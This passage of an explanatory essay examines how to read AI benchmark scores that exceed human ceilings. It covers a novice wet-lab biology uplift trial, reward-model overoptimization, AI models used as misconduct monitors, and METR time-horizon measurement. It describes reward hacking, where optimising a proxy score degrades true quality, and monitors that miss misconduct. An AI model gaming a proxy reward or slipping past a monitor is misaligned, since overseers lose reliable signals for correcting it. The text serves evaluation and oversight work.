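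Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's trials found notable uplift in tasks related to acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to its decision to place Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of safeguards. They also note that earlier uplift studies had very few participants, sometimes only 8 to 10. A result from so few people can be enough to justify a precaution, though it would be a poor reason to trust a model.

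### Novices in a real laboratory

All of those tests took place on a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI also helps people do physical laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked without human guidance on tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Researchers commonly use this type of virus to deliver genes into cells.

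The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from. The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) succeeded.

AI seemed to help with some of the work. In the group with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues divided the later tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Because so few people had completed the tasks, the researchers added an analysis after the trial that pooled the tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied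 the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

A model can outscore experts and still make little difference in the laboratory, because the test leaves out much of the work. Specialists write the questions in precise terms and list the possible answers. A novice has to notice a problem, describe it, recognise a bad answer and carry out a good one by hand. In the trial, people with AI requested their first materials sooner than people without it, but were about as likely to request the right ones, and the models often gave them incorrect DNA sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

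Suppose a project requires a novice to find a procedure, choose the right materials and do the handwork. With the internet alone, the chances of success at these steps are 80%, 40% and 20%, so 6.4% of novices complete the project. If a model raises the first chance to 95% and leaves the others unchanged, 7.6% complete it. The model's answers about procedures could be far better than any expert's and still add barely a percentage point, because most novices fail at the other two steps.

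The trial was too small to detect even some fairly large effects. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that 18.8% of people without AI and 40.4% of those with it would complete the core tasks. At the much lower rates they observed, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%. It would have missed even a tripling of the odds about a quarter of the time.

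The trial also cannot show what newer models would do. Participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last few days. A later model that gives correct DNA sequences, or guides a user through a video call, could help with steps where the 2025 models did not. The participants were also novices, and someone with more training might make better use of the same answers. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

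The trial is therefore a good reason to doubt that a high test score translates directly into finished experiments, but not a reason to remove safeguards from a current model. To justify removing them, a trial would have to use current models and show more than "no significant difference". The upper end of its interval would have to be below the uplift that the overseer considers dangerous.

### When more training makes the model worse

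If a model scores above a human baseline because the people were careless, the reference may still be much more accurate than the model, and training on it can continue. But past peak ground truth, more training on the reference can teach the model mistakes.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) measured how this happens when developers train a language model to get high scores from a reward model. The researchers used a fixed "gold" reward model as a cheaper substitute for human judges of true quality. They trained other reward models, the proxies, on the gold model's preferences and optimised a language model for the proxies' scores. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

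In one method, the language model writes several answers and the proxy picks the best. The gold score then changes by approximately

d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's original ones (it is the square root of a statistical distance called KL divergence). The number α represents the initial benefit of optimising and β the damage that builds up. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, for example, optimising helps until d reaches 5, and by d = 10 it has undone all the improvement.

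Gao and colleagues found that α and β changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so they could predict the highest gold score for each size. But the proxy's score didn't show when the gold score had passed its peak.

This problem extends beyond the methods of 2022. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Rafailov and colleagues, who found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a reward model. The paper also points out that earlier researchers often didn't ask how much optimisation a given set of preference data can support. Developers can't assume that a limit measured for one dataset applies to another.

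The developer should keep some questions with established answers out of training and test the model on them regularly. If the model's score against the reference rises while its accuracy on these questions falls, the developer should go back to an earlier version. If both are rising, the reference is still useful, even if the model has passed the human baseline.

### Giving the model a job as monitor or judge

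A model that really does beat people on a test may still not be a good monitor. Suppose 100 of 10,000 AI agent runs involve misconduct. A person catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 300 harmless runs, so the person is right on 96.8% of runs. A model that flags nothing beats this human baseline by being right on 99% of runs, but it is useless as a monitor because it catches no misconduct.

The overseer should look at how many dangerous cases the monitor catches for a given number of false alarms. The test should include cases produced by the model it will monitor, since a monitor can miss mistakes that it would make itself.

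Being good at producing answers is also different from being good at judging them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, recently tested models on some tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. An overseer might reasonably use a leading model to check whether a program meets its specification, but have people decide whether a research plan is worth pursuing.

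### The shortage of ceilings

There are fewer and fewer human baselines that the most capable models haven't already beaten. On the pathogen test, all 13 models in the *Beam Model Technical Report* beat the experts' score of 31%, and the weakest scored 48.3%. Crossing an expert baseline can alert an overseer once, but after every leading model has crossed it, the baseline can't show which of them is more dangerous or how far beyond expert level they are.

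The same problem affects METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model is expected to complete half the time. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. If the model completes nearly all the tasks, there are too few failures to locate that point.

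*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Two months later, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

METR then added longer tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that models' time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. But *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) notes that most of the human times for the new set of tasks are estimates. Measuring the times for 40 tasks of 40 hours each, with three specialists attempting every task, would take 4,800 hours and cost $480,000 at $100 an hour.

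Even measured times depend on how evaluators treat people who fail. METR normally averages only the times of those who succeeded, which can make a hard task look shorter than it is. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raised models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. In a March 2026 note, METR suggested that correcting for random errors in task lengths could instead lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

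The trend is more reliable than the individual values. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At one doubling every 3.6 months, an error of that size equals a little over four months of progress. An overseer who plans to add safeguards when models reach a certain horizon should therefore have them ready at least four months before the estimated date. Getting a precise measurement first could take longer than that.

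### What a published claim should disclose

Outsiders can work out why a score is above a ceiling only if the publisher gives them enough information. A published claim should include:

- **The ceiling:** what kind it is, how and when someone measured it, and whether it applies to the same items as the model's score. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, for example, states that its virology result excludes the 172 of 279 questions that require images.
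- **The margin:** both scores, the number of items and people, and a confidence interval for the difference.
- **The people:** their expertise, time limit, tools and pay, how the testers combined their answers, and what happened to failed attempts. The publisher should mark any human figure that is an estimate.
- **The reference:** its estimated accuracy, from an audit that includes randomly chosen items on which the model and the reference agree.
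- **The selection:** how many models, runs, prompts and settings the developers tried, and whether they chose the winner before the final test.
- **Access to answers:** whether the model could have found the questions or answers during training or testing, and how it scored on new questions.
- **The individual answers:** results for each item, from both people and models. If the questions are hazardous, a trusted outside auditor can receive them instead.
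- **Anything withheld:** what kind of information is missing and whether the conclusion depends on it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how to handle withheld information. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose the removal and to state whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know which conclusions they would have to take on trust.
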